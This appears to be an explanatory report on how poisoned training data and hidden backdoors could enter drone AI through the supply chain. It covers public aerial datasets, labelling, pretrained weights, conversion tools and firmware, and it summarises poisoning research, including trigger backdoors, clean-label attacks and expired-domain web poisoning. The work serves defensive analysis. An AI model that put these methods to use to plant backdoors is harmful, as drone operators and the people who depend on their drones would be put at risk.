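# Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in drone AI: how they could enter through the supply chain and how far they can be detected

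## What AI does on a drone and how its software is supplied

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) is a drone together with its ground station, radio links and supporting software. Farmers, utilities, builders, rescue services and armed forces fly drones, in many cases with a person steering by controller. A growing number of drones also carry trained models that detect people or vehicles in camera images, plan a route or choose a place to land. Developers train these models on data rather than writing them line by line. The data, the finished models and the computers that run them often come from companies the buyer has never dealt with.

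Someone along that chain could corrupt the training data so that the model makes errors the attacker has chosen (data poisoning), or hide a function that the buyer did not ask for (a backdoor). Some claims about this danger come from laboratory experiments, some from products on sale, and some are warnings from officials or advocates with no known case behind them. These kinds of evidence are easily confused, but an experiment in which a researcher deliberately poisons a model is not evidence that any drone in use contains a poisoned one.

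### One camera frame, from lens to motors

A drone with AI on board typically carries two computers. The flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and carries out steering commands, while a more powerful companion computer usually runs the AI models. *Companion Computers*, a documentation page from the open-source autopilot project PX4, describes a setup in which the flight controller runs the core flight and safety code and the companion computer handles computationally heavy tasks such as collision prevention. A fast serial or Ethernet link connects the two.

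*Design and Structural Validation of a Micro-UAV with On-Board Dynamic Route Planning* (Ravikumar, Sundhar and Vijayakumar, 2025) describes a small search-and-rescue quadcopter built from commonly available parts. Its companion computer is a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and its flight controller is a Pixhawk 6C running PX4. The camera produces a grid of pixels, 640 by 480 in the speed tests, and ordinary code passes it to the Pi. There an object detector, YOLOv8n, takes about 48 milliseconds to return boxes around possible victims. Ordinary code then attaches a map position to each box and passes the list to a route planner.

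The planner is also ordinary code, and the team's published listing is nineteen lines long. By default, the drone flies back and forth across the search area in parallel lines. When a detection arrives, the planner interrupts this pattern, sends the drone to the three nearest detections in turn, removes them from the list and resumes the search. The Pi sends each destination over the serial link to the flight controller, where PX4 calculates how to fly there. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes the conversion of a navigation command into low-level quantities such as thrust and yaw rate (how fast the aircraft turns about its vertical axis). Speed controllers then drive the motors.

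The detector is the only learned step in the chain, and every later step depends on its output. The planner has no other information about what is on the ground. If the detector misses a person, the drone carries on along its grid, and if it reports a person where there is a bush, the drone flies to the bush. The fail-safes that the team set in PX4 do not respond to a wrong detection. They return the aircraft home if it leaves its permitted area or ten seconds after it loses its radio link, and they land it when the battery falls to 15 per cent. A single miss would not look suspicious, because YOLOv8n routinely makes mistakes without any tampering. It scored 0.734 on the team's own aerial images, on a scale where 1 would mean finding every object with no false reports.

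Other drones divide the work differently. The research quadrotor in *Fly0* (2026) has a much stronger companion computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, for sensor data and trajectories, but still leaves stable flight to PX4 on a small Pixhawk flight controller. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) runs a trained network on the flight controller itself, at the lowest level of control, with no companion computer. The network takes over work that ordinary code used to do, so this design lacks the rescue drone's clear boundary between learned components and ordinary flight code.

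According to PX4, a drone's links to the ground station and the cloud usually run through the companion computer, so the machine that runs the AI is often the one with the outside connection.

### Training, weights and updates

In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, a paper mostly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss explain learned behaviour using the example of a machine that catches a ball. An engineer can give the machine the equations of motion, including gravity, and let it calculate where the ball will land, or can throw balls at a learning system until it predicts the landing point from experience. The learning system will cope with wind and air resistance, which the equations may leave out. To adapt the calculating machine for the Moon, the engineer only has to change the number for gravity. The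 learning system has no such number, so it has to learn again, and afterwards nobody can tell whether any of its Earth behaviour remains.

What the learning system has instead is weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A detector is in effect a function f(x; w), which turns an image x into boxes by means of weights w. Developers collect n images and mark the right answer y on each one. Training software then adjusts w in many small steps so as to shrink the average error:

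(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer for image i is from the marked answer. The model learns what a person looks like from the air by training on the images and their marks, since the expression itself doesn't specify this. Whoever supplies that data therefore influences the finished weights without changing the drone's code.

Drone builders seldom have enough aerial images to train a detector from scratch. More often they take weights that someone else has trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of their own. Fine-tuning is inexpensive and tends to work well, but the builder may never have seen the data used to train the original weights.

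A detector like this does not normally keep learning during flight. Its weights stay fixed until somebody installs new ones. A programmer who repairs code can point to the lines that changed, but retraining a detector because it missed certain objects slightly changes millions of weights. Sheh and colleagues warn that with opaque systems it can be impossible to know how far such a "patch" corrects the underlying fault, or whether it has caused new errors elsewhere.

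### Backdoors in code and backdoors in weights

A software backdoor is a function hidden in ordinary code or firmware that gives someone access or control. It consists of instructions, such as code that accepts an undocumented password or opens a connection to an undeclared server. An expert with the source code can read those instructions. Working them out from the compiled firmware alone is much harder and may fail, but each instruction still has a definite meaning.

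A model backdoor, or Trojan, is a learned behaviour activated by a particular input, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries. The guidance adds that the complex structure of models makes such changes hard to detect before testing.

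Anyone can open a file of model weights, but the contents are hard to interpret. YOLOv8n has about 3.2 million weights, and a clean copy and a tampered copy would both be long lists of decimals. The program that multiplies the numbers together would be identical for each, so a reviewer who approves it can't tell from it which copy is on the drone. Nor could the reviewer identify the tampering as a particular line in the weights file. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, explains that traditional applications hold sensitive information in specific memory locations, while a neural network's knowledge is spread across its weighted connections.

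Attackers also trigger software backdoors and model backdoors differently. Many software backdoors need a message from outside, which an operator can prevent from arriving over the internet by keeping the drone offline. The trigger for a model backdoor can arrive through the drone's camera. The attacker doesn't need to gain access to anything, because the harm comes from the model giving a wrong answer at a chosen moment.

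An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data or by altering its weights directly. Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger, for instance by making a detector permanently worse at one class of object. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard taxonomy of these attacks, treats them as threats that arise because machine learning relies on data, in addition to the threats that traditional software faces.

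A model file can also carry an ordinary software attack. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners describe attackers who add malicious code to a model's package, so that the code runs when a user loads the file. File formats that store only weights and cannot execute code guard against this, but they don't protect against a model backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights.

### Who supplies the parts

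Component makers sell cameras, computers and flight controllers with firmware installed. Model and data suppliers publish or sell pre-trained weights and labelled image datasets. An integrator assembles parts and software from several suppliers into a finished drone, and the operator flies it. One company may fill several of these roles. For the AI alone, New Zealand's NCSC says a vendor may have to source or manage data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

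Even a small drone can have a long supply chain. The rescue drone that Ravikumar and colleagues built weighs under two kilograms, yet it relies on the Raspberry Pi, the Pixhawk, PX4, the ROS 2 robotics software, an existing detector and NCNN, a software package that cut the detector's running time to roughly a fifth. Converting the model for NCNN also changes the model file between training and flight. Ravikumar and colleagues chose every part themselves, whereas a fire department that buys a finished drone chooses only the product as a whole.

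Sheh and colleagues observe that the vendor who deals with the end user may not fully know what AI the product contains, and that users outside tightly integrated sectors such as defence often do not get the information they need to manage the risk. They advise operators to closely examine software updates advertised as adapting behaviour or optimising performance, since these often have AI components. An operator can therefore acquire a learned model through an update after buying the drone, without having decided to.

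### How the AI concern entered drone policy

US concern about foreign drones predates any concern about their AI models. In August 2017, the US Army ordered its units to stop using drones made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI. *UAS Cybersecurity*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers the familiar risks of foreign manufacture, flawed software and firmware, and connected phones and docking stations. It tells operators to scan all files with antivirus software but does not mention AI models or training data.

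On 3 January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control and supply-chain arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sought public comments before drafting a rule on drone technology from foreign adversaries, chiefly China and Russia. Commerce later withdrew the effort. The Bureau's request, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), reasoned that both governments can legally compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate, and could therefore direct a drone maker to build in vulnerabilities, exploit existing ones or push malicious updates. It also noted that companies based in China held at least 75 per cent of the US consumer drone market, according to press and industry reports from 2021, and that drones carry more sensors and connections every year. From this the Bureau identified "data exfiltration and remote access control" as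 the two primary areas of risk.

Its main example is a firmware update that the Chinese manufacturer Autel released in December 2023. The update disabled the company's drones inside "conflict zones" that the company chose, including Gaza, Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan. Owners could refuse it, but they would then receive no later updates. The episode is good evidence that a manufacturer can still restrict drones it has already sold, but it is not evidence about AI, because a rule that grounds a drone at certain coordinates needs no learned model.

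In its notice, the Bureau listed "artificial intelligence (AI) software or applications" among nine groups of components that it considered integral to a drone, alongside onboard computers, flight control systems and ground stations. It also warned that someone could corrupt or inject AI code in the supply chain to introduce vulnerabilities or functions affecting data access and control of the aircraft. It cited no incident in which this had happened.

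The Bureau of Industry and Security's wording fits a software backdoor better than a model backdoor. The two primary risks it names are data being sent abroad and remote control, and a poisoned detector that overlooks one type of vehicle involves neither. (The Bureau did mention altered readings from critical infrastructure, but as a result of remote access.) Its fifty questions also fit software backdoors better. The Bureau asked what controls should govern AI in drones, how manufacturers integrate third-party components into AI software, and who is responsible for updating it. It asked for the provenance of source code but not of training data.

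The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made this point in its *Comment on Securing the ICTS Supply Chain* (4 March 2025). The comment argues that current supply-chain requirements inadequately address dataset poisoning and embedded backdoors that could allow covert remote control or disruption. This is the group's judgement of the rules, not evidence that anyone had poisoned a drone. It seems to me a fair description of the gap in the Commerce notice.

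 It made three proposals.

The Center would require verified provenance for training datasets, auditable records of every third-party contribution to a model, and cryptographic authentication of AI updates. These requirements would reach furthest up the supply chain, to suppliers the operator never meets. They also depend on information that the vendor may not have, according to Sheh and colleagues.

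It would also require that operators can quickly override or disable AI functions when a drone behaves unexpectedly or erratically. The usual division between two computers makes this feasible. In *ROSflight 2.0* (2025), an open research autopilot, a safety pilot can fly the aircraft without the companion computer. But a pilot takes over when something looks wrong, and would have no reason to intervene if a search drone flew its grid perfectly but failed to detect one person.

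The Center for AI Policy asked for certification that includes stress tests against adversarial tactics, corrupted sensor data, false GPS signals and unforeseen conditions. These tests can reveal a fragile model, but a backdoored model may be quite robust and could pass unless the testers happen to show it something close to the trigger.

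## Where foreign-sourced data, models and code enter a drone

Building a drone's AI starts with collecting photographs. People label the objects in them, a developer trains a detector on the labelled photographs, and other companies adapt the detector to a chip, build the camera and write the firmware. Foreign material can enter at every step, and much of it comes from China. This dependence is not evidence of tampering, and an attacker could just as well corrupt a dataset made in the United States.

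### Public aerial datasets

Developers want images taken from the air because people and cars look different from a drone. They are tiny, seen from above at changing heights, and often blurred by motion, whereas in ordinary photographs they are fairly large and seen from the side. Two of the best-known free collections of aerial images come from Chinese universities.

The AISKYEYE team at Tianjin University created the VisDrone dataset with co-authors at American universities and companies. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020) report in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* that they used DJI Mavic and Phantom drones to collect 263 video clips and 10,209 still images in 14 Chinese cities. They then drew more than 2.5 million boxes by hand around objects of ten kinds, such as pedestrians and cars.

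Researchers at Wuhan University led the work on DOTA, a dataset of overhead images, including satellite images. Its first release, described in *DOTA* (2017), had 2,806 images and 188,282 marked objects. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger version with 11,268 images and about 1.8 million objects. China's national science foundation funded the studies, and the co-authors include researchers in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. The licence text reproduced in Hugging Face's *DOTA v2 Dataset with OBB* lists Google Earth, two Chinese satellites and the company CycloMedia as sources of the images.

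More than 100 teams entered the VisDrone challenges between 2018 and 2020, and DOTA's contests and scoring server drew about 1,300 registrations. VisDrone remains in regular use. In 2026, *SFFNet* used it to train a detector, *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* used it as the main benchmark, and *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* used it as one of two test collections. These examples suggest heavy use in research, but they do not show how many drones on sale carry a detector trained on VisDrone or DOTA.

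An integrator can train on VisDrone without downloading anything from Tianjin. Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLOv8 detector on the rescue drone, offers the dataset through its training software. According to Ultralytics' *VisDrone Dataset*, the software fetches three archives, about two gigabytes in total, from the company's storage on GitHub the first time a developer trains on the set. A script then converts the labels to the company's format, leaves out regions that the Tianjin team marked as ignored, and deletes the original folder. Voxel51 also provides the images in its own format, as described in its *Dataset Card for VisDrone2019-DET*, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts *VisDrone Dataset (YOLO Format)*, a modified copy without the original annotation files.

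These copies are ordinarily made for convenience, but whoever hosts one could change it. To corrupt VisDrone at its source, an attacker would need to be on the Tianjin team or control its files. To corrupt a copy, an attacker would need only the account that hosts it, but the change would affect only people who download from there.

The name "VisDrone" also does not identify a fixed set of files. Zhu and colleagues count 263 clips with 179,264 frames, Ultralytics gives 288 clips with 261,908 frames, and *Hybrid Visual Telemetry* cites 79 clips with 33,366 frames for the 2018 video benchmark. The differences probably reflect different editions and tasks, but an integrator who recorded only "trained on VisDrone" could not later establish which files went into the model.

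New Zealand's NCSC and its partners say that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but they are writing about AI in general and do not name either of these datasets.

### Labels and the people who draw them

An integrator that collects its own images still needs someone to label them, and may hire a contractor. The contractor sends back a file that gives the class and coordinates of the box around each object. One dishonest employee, or an attacker using one stolen annotator account, could falsify these labels without breaking into any other system, because annotators already have permission to change them.

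*Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief by Sherman (2025) for the Atlantic Council think tank, finds that established practices such as encryption and access controls cover many risks to AI data but would not adequately deal with poisoning. These practices keep outsiders away from the data, so they may not stop a poisoner who is allowed to edit it. Sherman recommends filtering the training data and checking that suppliers have proper safeguards.

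The integrator can inspect labels more fully than almost anything else in the chain by drawing the boxes over the images and looking, but checking them all takes a long time. VisDrone's 548 validation images alone contain 38,759 boxes, about 70 per image. At five seconds a box, one person would need about 54 hours to check those, and about 3,500 hours, nearly two working years, to check the 2.5 million boxes in the full collection.

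A buyer will normally check a sample of the labels. If a share p of the labels is wrong and the buyer checks n labels chosen at random, the chance of finding no wrong label is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one wrong label in every thousand and a sample of a thousand, that chance is about 37 per cent. A buyer who did find a wrong label would have little reason to suspect sabotage, since honest annotators also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cross-checked their boxes, which helps against carelessness but protects against a dishonest annotator only if the checker is independent of that annotator.

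### Pretrained weights

Ultralytics publishes pretrained detectors called YOLO26, including versions for aerial images that draw rotated boxes around ships, vehicles and other objects. The company trained these versions on the first edition of DOTA, a dataset from Wuhan, and its software downloads the weights automatically on first use. A developer who fine-tunes one of these versions using only local images is therefore still building on weights trained on foreign data.

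The integrator receives a file of model weights, 2.4 million of them in the smallest version. The integrator can run the model and measure its performance, but cannot use the weights to reconstruct a list of the training images. The published accuracy figures don't provide an independent check on the data either, because Ultralytics obtained them by submitting results to DOTA's own scoring server. If someone had corrupted DOTA at its source, both the training images and the labels used for scoring could be affected.

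Weights also spread more widely than the data they were trained on. DOTA's terms prohibit commercial use, but Ultralytics interprets the ban as applying to the dataset and not to weights trained on it. On that reading, a drone company may put the weights in a product but may not use the images commercially, so it has less reason to obtain the images and inspect them.

Several users have asked Ultralytics for weights trained on VisDrone. The company replied that it has no official ones and recommended fine-tuning a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A developer without the time or hardware to do this has to rely on weights uploaded by a stranger.

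New Zealand's NCSC and its partners cite 2025 research which found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms, and that the platforms' security checks were not flagging them. These were ordinary software attacks. They show that an attacker can get a harmful file onto a public hub, but not that anyone has hidden a model backdoor in a drone detector.

An attacker with an ordinary account can upload a new model and hope that someone picks it. The attacker would need control of the publisher's account or servers to replace weights that thousands of developers already download.

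### Conversion for the drone's chip

Developers seldom put a detector on a drone exactly as it was trained. Drones have limited computing power, so *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection* concentrates on the small and medium versions of popular detectors. Developers usually also convert the model to run fast on a particular chip.

Commercial drone manufacturers publish less about their parts than researchers do. Among published research designs, the rescue drone runs YOLOv8n on a Raspberry Pi using NCNN, an open-source package from the Chinese company Tencent, and the *Fly0* quadrotor has an Nvidia Jetson. Ultralytics' software can export its aerial detector to more than twenty formats, including formats for chips from Nvidia and Qualcomm in the United States, Hailo in Israel, and Rockchip and Huawei in China. These export options show which chips a developer could choose, but not which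 ones are in drones on the market.

Conversion changes the file for legitimate reasons. The software may merge neighbouring layers of the network, remove parts needed only in training, and store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation). For many chips, it also needs sample images to choose the rounding. The converted model no longer matches the original number for number, so comparing the two files can't show whether someone has tampered with it. It is more useful for the integrator to run both versions on the same images and compare the boxes. If the boxes agree, the conversion worked on those images, but it might still have changed the model's response to something the images did not include.

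To interfere at this point, an attacker would need to alter the conversion software or one of the packages it relies on. Such a change can spread widely. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the 2025 "Shai-Hulud" attack on a public registry of reusable code. The attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages, and routine updates carried the malicious code into as many as 25,000 projects. The attack did not involve drones or altered models, but developers get much of their AI software in the same way, through packages that they trust and rarely read.

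### Cameras and modules with AI already inside

Some cameras run a detector themselves. Sony's IMX500 image sensor, which Ultralytics supports as an export target, can run a neural network that the integrator chooses and loads. Other camera modules come with the supplier's model installed, and the integrator receives only the output, such as a list of boxes or a video with the boxes drawn in.

An integrator that buys a sealed module cannot see how its maker chose the training images, hired the annotators, picked the starting weights or converted the trained model, and may get no record of these steps. The integrator can point the camera at test scenes and record the module's output. An attacker would need a position at the module maker, access to the server that distributes its updates, or access to one of its suppliers, whose names the integrator may not know.

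### Flight firmware

An integrator's engineers can read the source code of open firmware such as PX4 and compile it themselves, but with a closed flight controller they receive only the compiled program.

A drone can run open code on its flight controller and still contain closed firmware elsewhere. The speed controller for each motor of a quadcopter, the satellite receiver and the radio are separate parts that often have their own firmware, which a review of PX4 would not cover.

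An attacker would need to change the source code, tamper with the computer that compiles it, or take over the update channel. The manufacturer already has all of this access. Manufacturers typically preload flight restrictions, for example around airports (Rout and Kumar, 2025, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*). Code that overrules the pilot is therefore a normal feature of many drones, and an inspector who finds such code still has to work out whether it does more than the manufacturer declared.

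### Flight data returned for retraining

A drone fleet collects images of the operator's own terrain, weather and equipment, and no public dataset contains these images. A company can label them, retrain the detector on them and send out the new weights as an update. This makes the model better suited to its work, but it also brings material from the field into training.

If the integrator retrains the model, it holds the images, labels and weights, and can inspect them as far as staff time allows. If a module supplier retrains it, the operator sends its images to the supplier and receives only a new version of the product. The supplier may also store the images abroad, which raises a separate confidentiality concern.

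An attacker could poison the uploads by using a stolen operator account or by getting into the storage that holds them. Someone who knows where the drones fly could also stage scenes for the cameras to record, without access to any computer. This would give them much less control over the result, because somebody else decides which images to keep and how to label them. This last route is a reasonable inference from how retraining works, not a documented attack on a drone fleet.

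### How much comes from China, and why the lower tiers are hard to see

For their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions*, US Marines Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert (2025) tried to trace the parts of three American drones. They cite press estimates that China makes about 70 to 80 per cent of the world's drones. Drones assembled in other countries also depend on Chinese parts. The thesis found that camera and sensor packages for a quadcopter like the X10 from Skydio, the largest US drone manufacturer, come exclusively from China and Taiwan. It also quotes an estimate from BotBlox, a British electronics supplier, that China made about 52 per cent of the world's printed circuit boards in 2020, compared with 4.9 per cent for the Americas.

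The finding about cameras needs some caution, because the thesis also mentions thermal cameras from the American company Teledyne FLIR and says that Skydio designs its own lenses. Where the students could not identify a part, they analysed a comparable one, so their figures are a better guide to what the market offers than to what is inside any particular X10.

Skydio's experience is firmer evidence of dependence. After China imposed sanctions on the company in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries while it looked for another supplier in Taiwan. The episode shows that China can interrupt supply to an American drone maker, but cutting off a part is very different from hiding something in it, and much easier to notice.

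The students contacted five drone companies and three replied, but the companies were reluctant to share parts lists or suppliers' names. At Skydio's factory, the only one they toured, the students inferred some suppliers from the shipping labels on boxes. A shipping label shows who sent the box, which may not be the company that made the chip inside or wrote its firmware.

An integrator has more leverage than a visiting student because it can make answers a condition of purchase for the companies that sell to it directly. But it usually has no contract with those companies' suppliers, who may regard their own sources as trade secrets. Sources also change, as Skydio's battery supplier did, so an accurate list can soon be out of date. An engineer can at least open the casing of a physical part and read the markings on a chip, but weights and training data have no such markings, so the buyer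 depends on whatever records the supplier kept, such as a bill of materials.

### What a domestic label leaves open

An American company might buy a vision module from another American company that fine-tuned the YOLO26 aerial weights on its own photographs of American roads. Both could truthfully describe their work as domestic, but the weights would still trace back to DOTA, and through it to Google Earth, two Chinese satellites and a team in Wuhan. A drone built in China may likewise run a detector that a Western company trained.

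"Made in" normally refers to where a company did the final work, but a model has no single place like that. People in different countries may have taken the training pictures, drawn boxes around the objects in them, trained the first weights, fine-tuned them and hosted the download, so a buyer who wants to know the model's origin has to ask about each step. Hardware has a milder version of this problem. BotBlox is British, but it tells customers that its boards come from factories in the United States, China and Thailand.

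Written records can also mislead. The header on the Hugging Face copy of the DOTA dataset lists an open licence that allows commercial use, but the full licence text below it allows only non-commercial use. This looks like a clerical error, but a buyer who relied on the header would be wrong about the licence, and finding out whether anyone altered the data is much harder than checking a licence.

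| Entry point | Access an attacker would need | What the integrator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Public aerial datasets | A place on the dataset team, or control of an account that hosts a copy | All images and labels, though too many to check one by one |
| Labelling contractors | One dishonest annotator or one stolen account | All labels; deliberate errors look like honest ones |
| Pretrained weights | An ordinary account to offer a new model; the publisher's account or servers to replace a trusted one | A file of numbers and its behaviour in tests, but often not the training images |
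| Conversion tools | Control of the conversion software or a package it uses | The model before and after, and whether the two agree on test images |
| Cameras and modules with AI inside | A position at the module maker or one of its suppliers, or control of its updates | Only the output, if the module is sealed |
| Flight firmware | Control of the source code, the computer that compiles it or the update channel | Source code if the project is open, otherwise a compiled program |
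| Flight data for retraining | An operator's account or the data store; with less control, the scene in front of the camera | Images, labels and weights if it retrains the model itself, otherwise only the update |

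## How poisoned training data changes a drone's model

False labels or altered images in a training set cause wrong behaviour only if the model learns it during training. How well an attack works depends mostly on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### From examples to behaviour

Training shrinks the average error in many small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a small batch of images and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

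w ← w − η · (1/m) Σ ∇ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here m is the number of images in the batch, ∇ℓ is the slope of the error with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of each step. According to *DETOUR* (2026), a study of attacks on object detectors, ℓ in a detector is typically the sum of two errors, one for the object's class and one for the position of its box. The formula is the same whether or not a label is true, so a poisoned image changes the weights just as any other image does.

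Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures of cars, and someone relabels 50 of them as trucks. If those 50 look like the rest, the usual error measure is lowest when the model answers "car" with 99.5 per cent confidence, a difference nobody would notice. But if the 50 also share a visual detail that appears in no other picture, every training example with that detail is labelled "truck", and the model minimises its error by answering "truck" whenever the detail appears. The other 9,950 pictures don't correct this, because none contains the detail. Real networks only approximate this ideal, but the example shows how half a per cent of the data can determine a model's answer in one narrow circumstance and barely affect it elsewhere.

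### Degradation, targeted errors and triggers

An attacker may only want to make the model less accurate. This takes a lot of poisoned data, because clean examples of the same objects contradict the false ones. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 20 per cent of the labels randomly changed, an undefended classifier was still right about 70 per cent of the time. A training method designed to resist bad labels raised that to 91 per cent.

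Small amounts of poison do less general damage than their share of the data might suggest. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small poisoned share ε moves the weights in proportion to ε but typically raises the error on clean data in proportion to ε². Training has already brought the error to its lowest point, where the curve is flat, so a small change in the weights raises the error only slightly. Halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The language models they trained did not follow this rule exactly. The damage grew as a non-integer power of the share, and that power varied with model size and training time. The damage still depended on the share, so an attacker who wants general damage needs more poison as the dataset grows.

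A targeted error is a mistake on one chosen input. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repeated three published attacks of this kind, altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images each time. The weakest attack made the model misclassify the chosen picture in 15 to 35 per cent of trials and the strongest in 95 to 100 per cent, depending on how strongly the images were altered. Accuracy on other pictures stayed at about 95 per cent. The attacks targeted a fixed picture, but a drone sees a vehicle from changing heights and angles, so the results don't show that an attacker could make a detector overlook a particular vehicle throughout a flight.

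Planting a trigger lets the attacker control the model's output on inputs that carry it. Han and colleagues also tested four published backdoor attacks, again with one per cent of the training set poisoned. The attacks succeeded 90 to 94 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy again stayed at about 95 per cent. A buyer who measured only clean accuracy would have had no reason to reject any of these models.

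All of these models were classifiers, which give one answer for a whole picture. A detector can go wrong in more ways. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists a wrong class, a box in the wrong place, too many boxes, and no box at all. On a search drone, a missing box would probably be the most harmful.

### Wrong labels and altered images

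Researchers call poisoned data with false labels "dirty-label". In a detector's training set, a label can be false because the class is wrong or the box is misplaced or missing. Training software normally treats unmarked areas as background, so a missing box around a person teaches the detector to ignore that person.

In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker slightly changes an image's pixels but leaves its correct label in place. A picture of a car still looks like a car and is labeled "car". But to the network, the altered pixels may resemble a different object, which it then learns to label "car". Liezenga and colleagues consider this the more realistic attack because it requires access only to the images. The changes are hard to get right because they must be too small for people to see but large enough to work.

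Whether an attacker changes labels or edits images can depend on their role, because a dishonest annotator may have no way to edit the images, and a supplier of raw images may not be the one who labels them.

People spot some kinds of poisoned images better than others. Zeng and colleagues asked human reviewers to pick out poisoned images, and the reviewers were good at finding those with false labels, though they still missed many. On correctly labelled images with altered pixels, known as clean-label poisons, they did about as well as chance and worse than most of the automated methods in the study. According to Han and colleagues, the reviewers were 48 professional annotators who looked at 16 attacks and missed more than 86 per cent of the clean-label poisons.

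### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers usually measure poisoning by the poisoning rate, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. Researchers studying large language models long assumed that an attacker had to poison a certain fraction of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption an attacker would need an impractical amount of poisoned text to affect them.

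Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each size normally received about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained every combination three times with different random starting points. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

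The team then gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much more like gibberish the output became with the trigger. A hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor. With 250, the backdoor worked about equally well in models of every size, although those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

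The team also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what drone builders do. They trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour that the team chose because it is easy to measure during training. More complicated behaviour may take more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. When they continued training on clean text in a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, so the study does not establish the claim by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov that 250 documents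 are enough for a language model "of any size".

The experiments did not include images. The general finding may well apply to vision because, as the car example illustrates, clean data cannot dilute an association that it never contradicts. The figure of 250 does not apply to the rescue drone's detector, because the detector has roughly a two-hundredth as many weights as the smallest language model in the study, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Drone datasets are also small. In VisDrone, 250 poisoned images would be 2.4 per cent of the still images, and a random check of 100 would include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time.

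Liezenga and colleagues had to poison far more of the training data than that to mislead a detector. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, pasted a visible patch onto some of the training images and relabelled the objects in those images as trucks. Then they fine-tuned two YOLO detectors on the data. With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, which they tried on only one detector, the patch worked in at most 10 per cent of attempts. At 40 per cent it worked in 35 to 52 per cent of attempts, but the detectors' score on clean images fell from about 94 or 95 to between 62 and 77, which a buyer would very likely notice. The detectors also mistook many unpatched vehicles for trucks, often at a similar rate, so some of the apparent successes probably came from the false labels rather than the patch. This was one attack on one small dataset, and another attack might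 need far fewer poisoned images.

### Altering public web datasets

The strongest vision result with a tiny share of poisoned data comes from a much larger dataset. Some web image datasets contain only addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that anyone who buys an expired domain can put different images at the old addresses. They calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60.

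The researchers bought some of these expired domain names to count downloads, but served no images from them. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with text. It gave the attacker's chosen answer for a particular image in 60 per cent of cases. To see whether anyone had already used the method, they searched two datasets for sites that had changed hands and now served different images. They found no malicious case. The closest match was a site whose new owner returned an advertisement in place of every image.

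After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a file that has been changed no longer matches its published hash. The most widely used download tool now has an option to check the hashes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, still gives the $60 figure in the present tense, but a developer who checks the hashes would reject the substituted pictures.

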